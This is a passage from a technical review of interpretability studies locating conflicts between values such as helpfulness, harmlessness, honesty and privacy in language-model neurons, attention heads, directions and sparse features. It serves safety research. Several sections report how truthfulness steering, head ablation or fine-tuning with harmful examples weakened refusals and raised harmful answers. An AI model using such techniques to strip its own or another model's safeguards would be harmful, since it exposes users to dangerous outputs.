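If two lists each contain 10% of all neurons and are independent, they share 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all neurons, or a tenth of each list. Tanwar and Atanasova report overlap differently, as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list contains a fraction *q* of all neurons and this ratio is *J*, the shared fraction of all neurons is

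s = 2qJ / (1 + J).

| Comparison | Ratio J | Share of each list | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Random lists with the same number in each layer | 30% | 46% | 4.6% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness lists | 50% | 67% | 6.7% |

The paper also states that the shared neurons make up less than 5% of the total, which does not fit a ratio of 50%. The 5% figure would fit if the lists shared just under half of their neurons, for a ratio of about 33%. Either way, the overlap is roughly five to seven times what independent lists would share.

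However, independent lists are too weak a baseline, because the high-scoring neurons are concentrated in the late layers. If both lists came entirely from the same fifth of the network, each would contain half the neurons there, and random choices within that fifth would share 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of all neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova allowed for this by drawing random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer, which gave the 30% in the table. The observed share is only about 1.4 times that baseline.

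The remaining excess is probably real, but it doesn't show that the values conflict. Both objectives require a model to read English and follow a conversation, so neurons that help with either skill could rank highly on both lists.

### Neurons that are active on any text

Mean activation makes this problem worse because it favours neurons that are active whatever the text is about. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions, summarise news and translate German, and listed the most active 40% of neurons in each layer for each of these tasks. Any two lists shared 68% to 72% of their neurons, while random lists would be expected to share 40%. The paper also gives a cross-task overlap of only 24% to 26% as evidence of specialised neurons, but that figure must use a different measure of overlap.

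The late layers, where Tanwar and Atanasova found most of their neurons, may be especially prone to such overlap. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different subjects at several depths. Overlap was high in an early layer, lower in the middle of the network, and higher again in a late layer. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) found that the Llama 2 neurons shared by many queries tended to be in the top layer and to promote common words, punctuation and the letters of multiple-choice options.

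The reward models show signs of the same problem. The helpfulness and harmlessness versions of each model started from the same pretrained network, so a neuron that was very active before fine-tuning could easily stay on both lists. Neuron activity also differed very little between the replies that human raters preferred and those they rejected. Mean activation may therefore be a poor indicator of what made one reply better than another.

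An invented example shows how this can mislead a search for a conflict between privacy and honesty. The table gives the mean activation of four neurons on text about privacy, text about honesty, and neutral text.

| Neuron | Privacy | Honesty | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Q | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| S | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

If we keep the top two neurons for each value, the lists are P and Q for privacy and P and R for honesty. They share P, which is equally active on neutral text. If we first subtract each neuron's score on neutral text, the lists become Q and S for privacy and R and S for honesty. They now share S, the only neuron that responds to both values. The overlap is one neuron in both cases, so comparing its size with chance would not have revealed that P was the wrong neuron.

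Some researchers remove neurons that appear on every list. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks, removes those on all seven lists, and calls the rest task-specific. This doesn't work with only two values, because the neurons on both lists are the ones under study. Researchers need at least one more list that is unrelated to either value.

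For the reward models, the most informative control would be a third specialised model, trained from the same starting network on an unrelated objective such as preferring shorter replies. If its list of neurons overlapped with the harmlessness list as much as the helpfulness list does, the overlap between helpfulness and harmlessness would not be evidence of anything specific to that pair. If it overlapped much less, researchers could repeat the patching on the neurons that are on both the helpfulness and harmlessness lists but not on the third.

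Another option is a score that does not depend on how active a neuron is. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream with a direction associated with a value. The score is large in magnitude if the two vectors point in similar or opposite directions, and its sign shows whether the neuron supports or opposes the value. They also measure "value leakage", in which strengthening one value strengthens others. Their measure ignores decreases, so it would miss the kind of change expected from a conflict, such as benevolence weakening when achievement is strengthened.

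*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the control with an unrelated objective. It scored neurons by how much their activity on the same text differed between a model before and after safety training. Copying the activity of the top 20,000 neurons, about 3% to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained model restored more than 90% of its safety performance. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The top neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped substantially, while those for abilities such as reasoning were distinct. Giving the shared neurons the activity they had after helpfulness training made the models less safe, and giving them the activity they had after safety training made the models less helpful.

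These results are better evidence than mean activation that helpfulness and safety share neurons for reasons beyond general language processing. They don't show whether the shared neurons respond to the values themselves or to something that both kinds of training change, such as how readily a model complies with a request. Tanwar and Atanasova also computed a change score, but used it only to choose neurons for ablation. They could recalculate the overlap from those scores without training another model.

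## Locating the conflict in attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B, a typical mid-sized open model, has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons but only 1,024 attention heads, few enough that researchers can examine each one separately. Heads are the only parts of the network that move information between tokens. In the telephone example, the colleague's wish for privacy can affect the answer only if some head carries it from the note on file towards the token where the answer begins.

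### Probing a head

The usual way to link heads to a value is probing, which measures how well a head's output predicts a label:

1. Collect answers labelled for one value, such as true and false answers to the same questions.
2. Run the model on each question and answer together, and record every head's output at the last token.
3. For each head, train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from that output.
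4. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on examples held out of training.
5. Mask the top heads by shrinking their output almost to zero, and measure how the model's answers change.
6. Mask the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

The probe computes p = σ(θ · x), where *x* is the head's output, θ is a vector of learned weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. High probe accuracy shows that the head's output contains information about the label, but only the last two steps test whether the model uses that information.

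### Value heads in six models

Ma and colleagues followed this procedure in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They probed for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness, and for coherence, complexity and verbosity, which are closer to style. They call the heads that best predict a value its "value heads".

In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of the 1,152 heads predicted harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence with an accuracy above 0.8. More heads predicted complexity and verbosity. The best heads for the three main values were mostly in the middle layers, and the other models showed a similar pattern.

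The ranking of heads can depend heavily on how researchers label the data. Coherence ratings ran from 0 to 4, and the main analysis compared answers rated 4 with those rated 0 or 1. When the researchers compared 4 with 0 only, the new ranking for Llama-3.1-8B correlated with the old one at 0.24. Masking the heads from the first ranking lowered the model's coherence score from 0.79 to 0.22, while masking those from the second raised it to 0.85. For helpfulness, the two rankings correlated at 0.81.

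### How much of the damage is specific

For the masking test, Ma and colleagues used the top 15% of heads for each value and had a language model judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers judged safe on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and the share judged honest on TruthfulQA. The "random" columns give the average of five random draws, with the standard deviation in brackets.

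| Model | Safe: original | Random | Value heads | Honest: original | Random | Value heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.35 (0.10) | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.40 (0.08) | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.44 (0.12) | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.55 (0.19) | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.58 (0.08) | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 0.39 (0.14) | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.51 (0.08) | 0.34 |
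| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.35 (0.12) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.54 (0.07) | 0.37 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.16 | 0.17 (0.04) | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.48 (0.03) | 0.26 |

Masking random heads often did considerable damage. On a second set of harmful requests, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers from 0.48 to 0.28, while masking the value heads lowered it to 0.22. About three quarters of the drop from masking the value heads therefore did not depend on which heads the probes had chosen.

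On JailbreakBench, Ma and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between masking value heads and masking random heads in four of the six models. But they compared the value heads with the average random draw, which does not show how often a single random draw would do as much damage. With value heads masked, the harmlessness score was never more than two standard deviations below the random average, and in Yi-1.5-9B it was slightly above that average. For honesty, the gap ranged from about two to nine standard deviations. The evidence for specialised honesty heads is therefore much stronger than the evidence for specialised harmlessness heads.

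Even the honesty result needs a stricter comparison. The value heads were concentrated in the middle layers, so masking them could do more damage simply because those layers matter more for any answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of refusals in multiple-choice tests, avoids this problem by choosing random heads from the same layers as the heads it studies.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether masking harmed general language ability by measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text. The scores with and without masking were identical to two decimal places in every model they tested, even when they masked random heads. That is hard to believe, because the same kind of masking lowered Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score by a third. The masks may not have been active during this check, so it is weak evidence that masking value heads leaves other abilities intact.

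The separate datasets create another problem, since a head that seems to track honesty may instead track some habit of wording that distinguishes true from false answers in TruthfulQA. "Harmlessness" may mean little more than refusal here, since the judge's instructions defined a safe answer as one that avoids responding to the harmful request. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully establish causality.

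Attention heads that predict a behavior well can have little influence on it. Many heads predicted verbosity, but masking the best predictors barely changed how often the judge called answers verbose.

### Heads shared by harmlessness and honesty

Masking the heads for any one of harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness also affected the other two values. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the lists of heads. They report the number of shared heads for four models, along with the angles between the values' directions in those heads. Each direction is the usual difference between a head's average outputs on positive and negative examples.

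| Model | Heads shared by harmlessness and honesty | Share of each list | Mean angle, harmlessness and honesty | Mean angle, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 62% | 94° | 64° |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 59% | 94° | 66° |
| Qwen3-8B | 116 | 67% | 87° | 72° |
| Qwen3-4B | 116 | 67% | 89° | 69° |

Two independent lists would share only 15% of their heads, although the concentration in the middle layers would raise that figure. The large overlap also contradicts the assumption in the paper's theoretical analysis that most value heads serve a single value. Some of the shared heads may help with judgments of any kind.

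The angle θ between two value directions determines how far a push towards one value also moves a head's output towards the other. A push of one unit along the harmlessness direction moves the output cos θ units along the honesty direction, which is about −0.07 at 94° and −0.5 at 120°. The same push moves the output +0.44 units along the helpfulness direction, where the angle is 64°. Harmlessness and helpfulness therefore tend to point the same way in the heads they share, despite their reputation for conflict, while harmlessness and honesty are close to independent.

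Ma and colleagues describe the heads with angles between 90° and 120° as a small subset that may reflect a fundamental tension between harmlessness and honesty. In both Llama models, however, the median angle was above 93°, so more than half the shared heads had angles above 90°, mostly by a few degrees. An angle a few degrees above 90° is weak evidence of conflict in any one head, because a head's output in these models has 128 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are more than 5° from a right angle about a third of the time.

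The angles also do not show how the two values affect the answer, which depends on how later layers use the head's output. Suppose the harmlessness direction is (1, 0), the honesty direction is (0, 1), and a token's logit rises along (1, −1). The two directions are at right angles, but moving along the harmlessness direction raises the logit and moving along the honesty direction lowers it. A shared head can also feed separate neurons for each value. No prompt in the separate datasets sets harmlessness against honesty.

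### Truthfulness against refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) first identified a conflict in behaviour, then looked for the heads behind it. They found that two existing methods for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct more truthful also made it answer more harmful requests. The same happened when they steered the model away from a direction associated with false answers. At a moderate steering strength, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 15.6%, and the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. At the highest strength, accuracy reached 26.1% and the share of harmful answers reached 74.8%. Strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, so steering along a random direction at the same strength would be a useful comparison.

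To find "hallucination heads", which favour false answers, Mahmoud and colleagues ablated each head *h* and calculated

C(h) = [log P(wrong) − log P₋ₕ(wrong)] − [log P(right) − log P₋ₕ(right)],

where P is the probability the intact model gives an answer and P₋ₕ is the probability after the ablation. If removing a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.6 and that of the right answer by 0.2, its score is +0.4, so the head favours the wrong answer. Comparing refusals with harmful answers in the same way identified refusal heads.

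Mahmoud and colleagues report that the two groups of heads overlapped notably, but they give no count. Steering for truthfulness weakened both groups, which would explain why refusals became less frequent. When the researchers disabled 20 of the shared heads as a test, the model gave more harmful answers. But they had chosen these heads partly for supporting refusal, so we would expect this result even if the heads had no effect on truthfulness.

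The question format could also have produced some of the overlap. In both searches, the model had to answer with the letter A or B. A head that writes whichever letter the model has chosen would support the false answer when the model is mistaken and the refusal when it refuses, so it could appear on both lists. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found heads like this in Llama-3.1-8B, which promote the answer letter on questions the model mostly refuses. Ablating ten of them lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised a measure of refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect.

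### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a way to stop later fine-tuning from weakening refusals. They trained a sparse autoencoder on attention outputs and used it to find features in the shared heads that were tied to refusal but not to hallucination. At each fine-tuning step, they removed the part of the gradient that lies in the space these features span. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the same kind of projection to protect general capabilities.

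The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on commonsense questions, sometimes with 10% harmful examples added. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Task accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks. StrongReject is another set of harmful requests.

| Training data | Method | Task accuracy | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
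|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Harmless | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Harmless | LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Harmless | LoRA with protection | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 10% harmful | LoRA | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| 10% harmful | LoRA with protection | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

The paper reports a gain of about 19 points in task accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning, but this comes from an arithmetic error. The paper lists the average for ordinary fine-tuning as 56.15%, but the seven scores average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points. Compared with plain LoRA, which is a fairer baseline, the protection lowered accuracy by one or two points.

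The safety benefit is clearest with the harmful examples. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left 40.0% of answers harmful on AdvBench and 23.0% on StrongReject, so the choice of features mattered.

After fine-tuning on harmless data, the protected model also scored 36.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 34.8% for the original model and 33.2% with plain LoRA. A model can therefore keep both truthfulness and refusal through the same training, which suggests that at least part of the conflict is interference. But the training was on commonsense tasks, and the truthfulness gain was small. The experiment does not show whether protection would also prevent the loss of refusals that came with the much larger truthfulness gains from steering.

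### When honesty calls for a refusal

Honesty sometimes favours refusing, as when a model does not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's phone number, another asks for something it should not provide, and the other two are similar requests that it can answer. All four share a topic and format, which largely avoids the problem of using a separate dataset for each value.

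In six models, the average change in activations from an answerable prompt to a refused one was similar for safety refusals and knowledge refusals. The cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly. The two kinds of refusal separated mainly in the last layers. Ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the part of the change specific to knowledge refusals reduced that part much more than ablating random heads did.

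A search for conflict between honesty and harmlessness may give opposite results depending on which aspect of honesty the prompts test. Giving correct facts can work against refusal, while admitting ignorance partly relies on the same direction as refusal.

### When the conflict happens in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the pushes to refuse and to comply can each strengthen or weaken as they do. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at each token of the reasoning. In several models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

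Yin and colleagues then passed each head's output at the drop through the probe separately. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Before any intervention, the rate on JailbreakBench was 32.0% for one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 31.2% for another. The researchers did not ablate more heads when generating answers because that could make the text incoherent. These tests used harmful requests, so they do not show whether the ablation also made the models refuse harmless ones.

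Fine-tuning was a more practical fix. Yin and colleagues trained the same two models on the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, in which the refusal score fell furthest. The rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench dropped to 5.0% and 3.0%, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, fell by one point or less.

It is less certain that a refusal was forming during the reasoning. The probe learned to separate refusals of harmful requests from answers to ordinary ones, so it may have detected that the request was harmful rather than that the model was about to refuse. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately in six Qwen reasoning models. Harmfulness was detectable throughout the reasoning, but the push towards refusal words, which came mainly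 from the feed-forward layers, stayed weak until the answer began. The heads that Yin and colleagues found might therefore work by keeping information about harm from reaching those layers, although the two studies mostly examined different models.

*First Token Matters* (2026) found that deep layers suppress refusal words at the first token of the reasoning and favour openings such as "Okay". They did so even when the model later refused, so this early suppression does not determine whether the model refuses.

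Other heads support refusal. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 15.4% with it off. When reasoning is off, the prompt contains an empty space where the reasoning would go, and some heads, mostly in the lower layers, attend strongly to that space when the request is harmful. Ablating these heads lowered the probe's refusal score more than ablating random heads did.

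Even the most influential single head may have little control over whether a model refuses. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched individual heads in a Llama model that wrongly refused harmless requests. Patching any one head reversed at most 3 of 49 such refusals and none of the 10 refusals of harmful requests. A search that tests heads one at a time could miss a conflict that depends on many heads together.

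## Reading the conflict from directions and sparse features

Even when no single attention head controls a conflict, it can show up in the residual stream, where many small contributions towards protecting someone's privacy can add up to a movement along one direction. Researchers can look for that direction without knowing which parts of the network produced it. This works only if the network represents the conflict along a single direction, which some researchers doubt.

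Che and Wu looked for a direction that many conflicts share. Their method, Constitutional Value Potentials, gives each value a number and reads a conflict between two values from the difference between their numbers. If it works, researchers can predict how a model will resolve a conflict between honesty and privacy from its answers to other conflicts, without labelling any answers to that one.

### From pairs of values to single values

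The method has four steps:

1. For each pair of values *i* and *j*, record the model's activations while it answers, and fit a linear predictor of the judged margin, which is positive when the answer favours *i*. Scale the predictor's weights to length 1. This gives a direction w(i, j) that points towards answers favouring *i*.
2. Find the dimension that the directions for all the pairs have most in common. This is a unit vector *u*, the shared axis.
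3. Give each value a loading λ, so that the difference between two loadings matches how far the pair's direction extends along the shared axis.
4. For a new pair, use the difference between the two loadings to predict the margin.

In step 3, the loadings add up to zero and minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

[u · w(i, j) − (λ(i) − λ(j))]².

For an activation *h*, the predicted margin in step 4 is

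m(i, j) = (λ(i) − λ(j)) × (u · h).

The "potential" of value *i* is λ(i) × (u · h), so the margin is the difference between two potentials. With several shared dimensions, *u* becomes a matrix with one row per dimension, and each loading becomes a vector. Before fitting, Che and Wu subtract the average activation for each priority clause so that a predictor cannot succeed just by detecting the clause.

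In an invented example with three values and one dimension, the direction for honesty over helpfulness extends 0.5 along the shared axis, and the direction for privacy over helpfulness extends 0.4. Loadings of 0.2 for honesty, 0.1 for privacy and −0.3 for helpfulness fit both measurements exactly. These loadings put honesty 0.1 above privacy, even though the fit used no answers to conflicts between those two. An activation 2 units along the axis gives predicted margins of +1.0 for honesty over helpfulness, +0.8 for privacy over helpfulness and +0.2 for honesty over privacy. At −2 units, all three margins change sign.

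With one dimension, every conflict depends on the same number, u · h, so the method cannot represent a state that strengthens honesty against helpfulness while weakening privacy against helpfulness. Multiplying u · h by 0.1 or by 0.4 gives the same ranking of answers, so only the sign of the loading difference matters when ranking answers to one conflict. When the difference is small, a small change in a measurement can flip that sign. If the first measurement had been 0.35 instead of 0.5, honesty minus privacy would have been −0.05, and the ranking would have been reversed.

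### Predicting which value prevails

Che and Wu tested the method on 16 pairs drawn from ten values, in Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They left out one pair at a time, built its direction from the other pairs, and checked how well it ranked the responses. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen response favouring the first value gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen response favouring the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC over pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, depending on the model.

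These averages cover only 9 to 12 pairs per model, because Che and Wu excluded pairs where the clause alone largely determined the outcome. They also come from activations averaged over the whole finished response, which already shows which value won, so the direction may partly be detecting the content of the answer.

Predicting the outcome before the answer begins is more informative. Che and Wu tried this on three pairs of values: harmlessness against helpfulness, honesty against helpfulness, and privacy against autonomy. They still took the shared axis from other pairs, but used labels from the target pair to fit how strongly its outcome depends on the axis. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the words of the prompt.

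| Activations from | Priority clause in the prompt | Labels from the target pair | Shared axis | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole response | Yes | No | 0.69–0.81 | not reported |
| The last token of the prompt | Yes | Yes | 0.79–0.88 | 0.68–0.70 |
| The last token of the prompt | No | Yes, from prompts with a clause | 0.73–0.79 | 0.47–0.54 |

The first row can't be compared with the others because it scores each version of the clause separately, while the second row pools them. Pooling lets a predictor raise its score by using the clause version, and a predictor that used nothing else scored about 0.7. The last row avoids this problem because its prompts contain no clause. On those prompts, the word classifier did no better than guessing, but the shared axis still carried information about the outcome.

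The activation at the last token of a prompt is the same every time the model runs on that prompt, so a reading taken there cannot predict differences between repeated answers. It can only identify prompts that tend to favour one value.

### Steering the outcome

To test whether the composed directions also affect behaviour, Che and Wu steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 12, on requests with no priority clause. At every token they replaced the activation *h* with

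h + (α − u · h)u,

which fixes its component along the unit direction *u* at the value α, whatever it was before. They set α to plus or minus 30% of the typical length of an activation. The swing is the average margin with the positive setting minus the average with the negative one.

Directions composed without labels from the pair being tested produced an average swing of 42.8 points across eight pairs of values, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair's own labels and 3.2 for random directions. All eight composed directions moved the outcome the intended way, but the effect for honesty against wellbeing was small, and some individual random directions caused large changes. Each average is based on 40 responses per setting, and some of the test requests were also used to choose the layer and the strength.

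Even a large swing towards privacy could leave autonomy ahead, because the model strongly favoured autonomy over privacy without steering. Measuring the share of individual requests on which the winning value changed would test more directly whether the axis is a conflict site. Steering also made the output somewhat less fluent. With the positive setting, the judge rated coherence at 85 out of 100 for composed directions and 88 for random ones.

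### Where the method fails

The method works best on conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, where the composed directions predict almost as well as directions fitted to the specific pair of values. It does worse on conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

Some of these failures come from the sign problem in the earlier example. Che and Wu fitted loadings to ten pairs, then used them to predict the order of values in six new pairs. The loadings correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing in two Qwen models, but they reversed the order of honesty and privacy, and of fairness and privacy. "Above" refers to the order of the loadings along the axis, not to which value the model usually favours.

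Privacy appeared in only one of the ten original pairs, against autonomy, so the method had to infer privacy's position relative to honesty through a chain of other conflicts, where errors add up. Across repeated resamples of the requests, the honesty–privacy sign was wrong 88% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B and 85% in Mistral. In Mistral, one weakly supported direction in the chain was honesty against wellbeing, which depended on between 9 and 27 responses that went against the clause's usual outcome.

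Adding every protective pair except the one being tested to the fit helped in some models. The honesty–privacy sign was then correct in 97% of resamples for Qwen2.5-14B, but in only 51% for Mistral, which is about chance.

The other kind of failure occurred in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, where the direction for fairness against privacy was almost perpendicular to the shared axis. The axis therefore has little information about that conflict, even with the correct sign. More data would not fix this, because the method would need another dimension.

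### A common arena or a leaning towards compliance

The shared axis could be a part of the network's activity where many different values compete. It could also just measure how inclined the model is to do what the user asks.

The choice of conflicts makes the second explanation plausible. Nine of the ten original pairs set another value against helpfulness or autonomy, both of which usually favour giving users what they want. In the sample requests that Che and Wu list, the user always asks for the less cautious option, such as help with cashing out a retirement account early. A direction for "do less of what the user asked" would point towards the other value in every case. All nine pairs extended in the same direction along the shared axis, by 0.33 to 0.65, while the protective pairs extended by at most 0.32 in either direction. Che and Wu suggest that the axis captures a broad contrast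 with helpfulness or autonomy more than distinctions among protective values.

The steering results fit both explanations. Pushing along the shared axis changed outcomes about as much as pushing along each pair's own direction, with average swings of 52.1 and 50.4 points over ten pairs. When the researchers steered the other nine pairs with a direction fitted to one, the swing exceeded 10 points in 86% of cases. Adding a second dimension improved prediction by no more than 0.017, but only one of the five pairs in that test, honesty against wellbeing, was a protective pair, the kind for which a second dimension would be most useful. The other four involved helpfulness or autonomy.

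Che and Wu checked whether their shared axis was just a refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on other responses from the average on refusals. The two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B, but removing the refusal direction left most of the predictive signal intact. Across four models, the composed readings also had a higher AUROC than readings from the refusal direction, by 0.04 to 0.15, although the difference in the smallest model could have been due to chance.

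This shows that the axis represents more than outright refusal. It could still reflect a leaning towards compliance, because the judge marked a response as a refusal only if it disengaged completely. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal direction came from 434 refusals, and Mistral refused in only 5 of 15,160 responses, too few to compute one. Most responses presumably complied to some degree, with warnings, omissions or a milder version of what the user wanted. Removing a direction for complete refusal doesn't necessarily remove that variation.

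A better control would use requests where complying with the user favours the protective value. For example, a user might ask the assistant to remove colleagues' names from a report, while the developer's instructions call for complete reports. Privacy should still lie at its usual end of the axis if the axis tracks protection, but at the opposite end if it tracks compliance with the user.

The prompts about Dana's absence would also help, because "Yes" and "No" both answer the colleague's question. Some evidence suggests the axis could do well on them. In Qwen2.5-14B, it ranked responses to honesty–privacy conflicts with an AUROC of 0.93, even though the two values' loadings differed by only 0.007. An axis that measured only compliance should not produce that ranking unless one of the two values lined up with compliance in those requests too. For now, it seems safest to treat the axis as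 mostly a measure of leaning towards or away from what the user wants, with some additional information about particular conflicts.

### Finding sparse features that matter for a conflict

A single direction can mix several things, and sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate them. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained one on reward models built from small Llama models. For an activation *x*, the autoencoder computes

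z = TopK(W(x − b)), and then x̂ = Dz + b.

Here *W* and *D* are learned matrices, *b* is a learned offset, and TopK keeps only the 64 largest of the 16,384 entries of *z*, which replaces the usual penalty on total activity. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of *z* is how active that feature is. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction x̂. Shi and colleagues first trained on 100 million tokens of general text, then on text from safety comparisons, which are too scarce to train on alone.

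To find safety features, they compared the response that raters chose in each pair with the one they rejected. If h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total activity on the chosen and rejected responses, its score is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where *C* is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4 if *C* is 100. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top-scoring features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating.

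The score can mislead because it uses totals, so a feature that is equally active on every sentence gets a positive score if the chosen responses are longer. A description can also mislead, for example by saying that a feature responds to moral judgments when it responds to a word such as "morally". GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature in *SAFER* as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but the feature's score of +0.59 means it was more active on the chosen responses. A refusal that names the harm it is avoiding could produce this result.

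Researchers could use the same score to find features for a conflict by applying it to the *Safe RLHF* pairs where the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings disagree. This would rank features from most active on the more helpful responses to most active on the more harmless ones. Features for complying and refusing would probably fill the two ends of the ranking, which would then have the same problem as Che and Wu's axis.

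To switch a feature on or off while the model runs, researchers replace the activation *h* with

h + (v − a)d,

where *d* is the feature's direction, *a* its current activity and *v* the activity they want. Setting *v* to 0 switches the feature off. Setting it to a high value from normal use switches it on. This leaves the rest of the activation as it was, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

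### Features that predict the outcome but barely control it

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives a useful standard for whether a direction controls a behaviour. Adding the direction should produce the behaviour, and removing the direction should suppress it. A direction that accurately predicts the behaviour will not necessarily do either.

The clearest example is *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), a study of cultural norms that tested three models on 9,261 everyday scenarios set in 75 countries. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand presents a plan with several errors. Some versions of the prompt state a false norm, here that people generally give direct criticism. A model "resists" if its advice still follows the documented custom of pointing out errors indirectly. The false norm sets accuracy against deference to the prompt,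 which is close to a conflict between honesty and compliance, although some failures occur because the model doesn't know the custom.

Arif and colleagues first built a direction for the conflict without looking at any answers. They ran each scenario with the country and the norm, with only one of them, and with neither, and calculated

I = h(both) − h(country) − h(norm) + h(neither).

If the network just added the effects of the country and the norm, *I* would be zero. The direction is the average of *I* for false norms minus the average for true ones, much like the subtraction suggested for the notes about Dana. An activation's projection onto this direction predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.731 in Qwen-3.5-27B, but only 0.575 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. All three models therefore represented the mismatch between country and norm, but in Llama and Gemma it was only weakly related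 to the answer.

A probe trained on the models' answers did much better, with AUROCs of 0.791 for Llama, 0.841 for Gemma and 0.917 for Qwen before the answer began. In Qwen, a single SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 34 onwards. At layer 34, it was active in 89% of the answers that resisted a false norm and 37% of those that did not. It was also active in 65% of the cases where Qwen departed from a true norm, so it was not a detector of false norms. It seems to track whether the model is about to go against what the prompt states.

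Arif and colleagues tested whether switching this highly predictive feature on or off would control the outcome. They used 200 scenarios and compared the effect with that of a random feature from the same layer.

| Change to Qwen | Answers that resist, resistance feature | Answers that resist, random feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Switched off | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| Switched on | 49.5% | 46.0% |
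| Switched on at three times the strength | 49.5% | 44.8% |

Switching the feature off did not change the rate of resistance. Switching it on raised the rate by about three points, and the 95% interval for its advantage over the random feature had a lower bound of zero. The interventions did affect the output, since they changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers.

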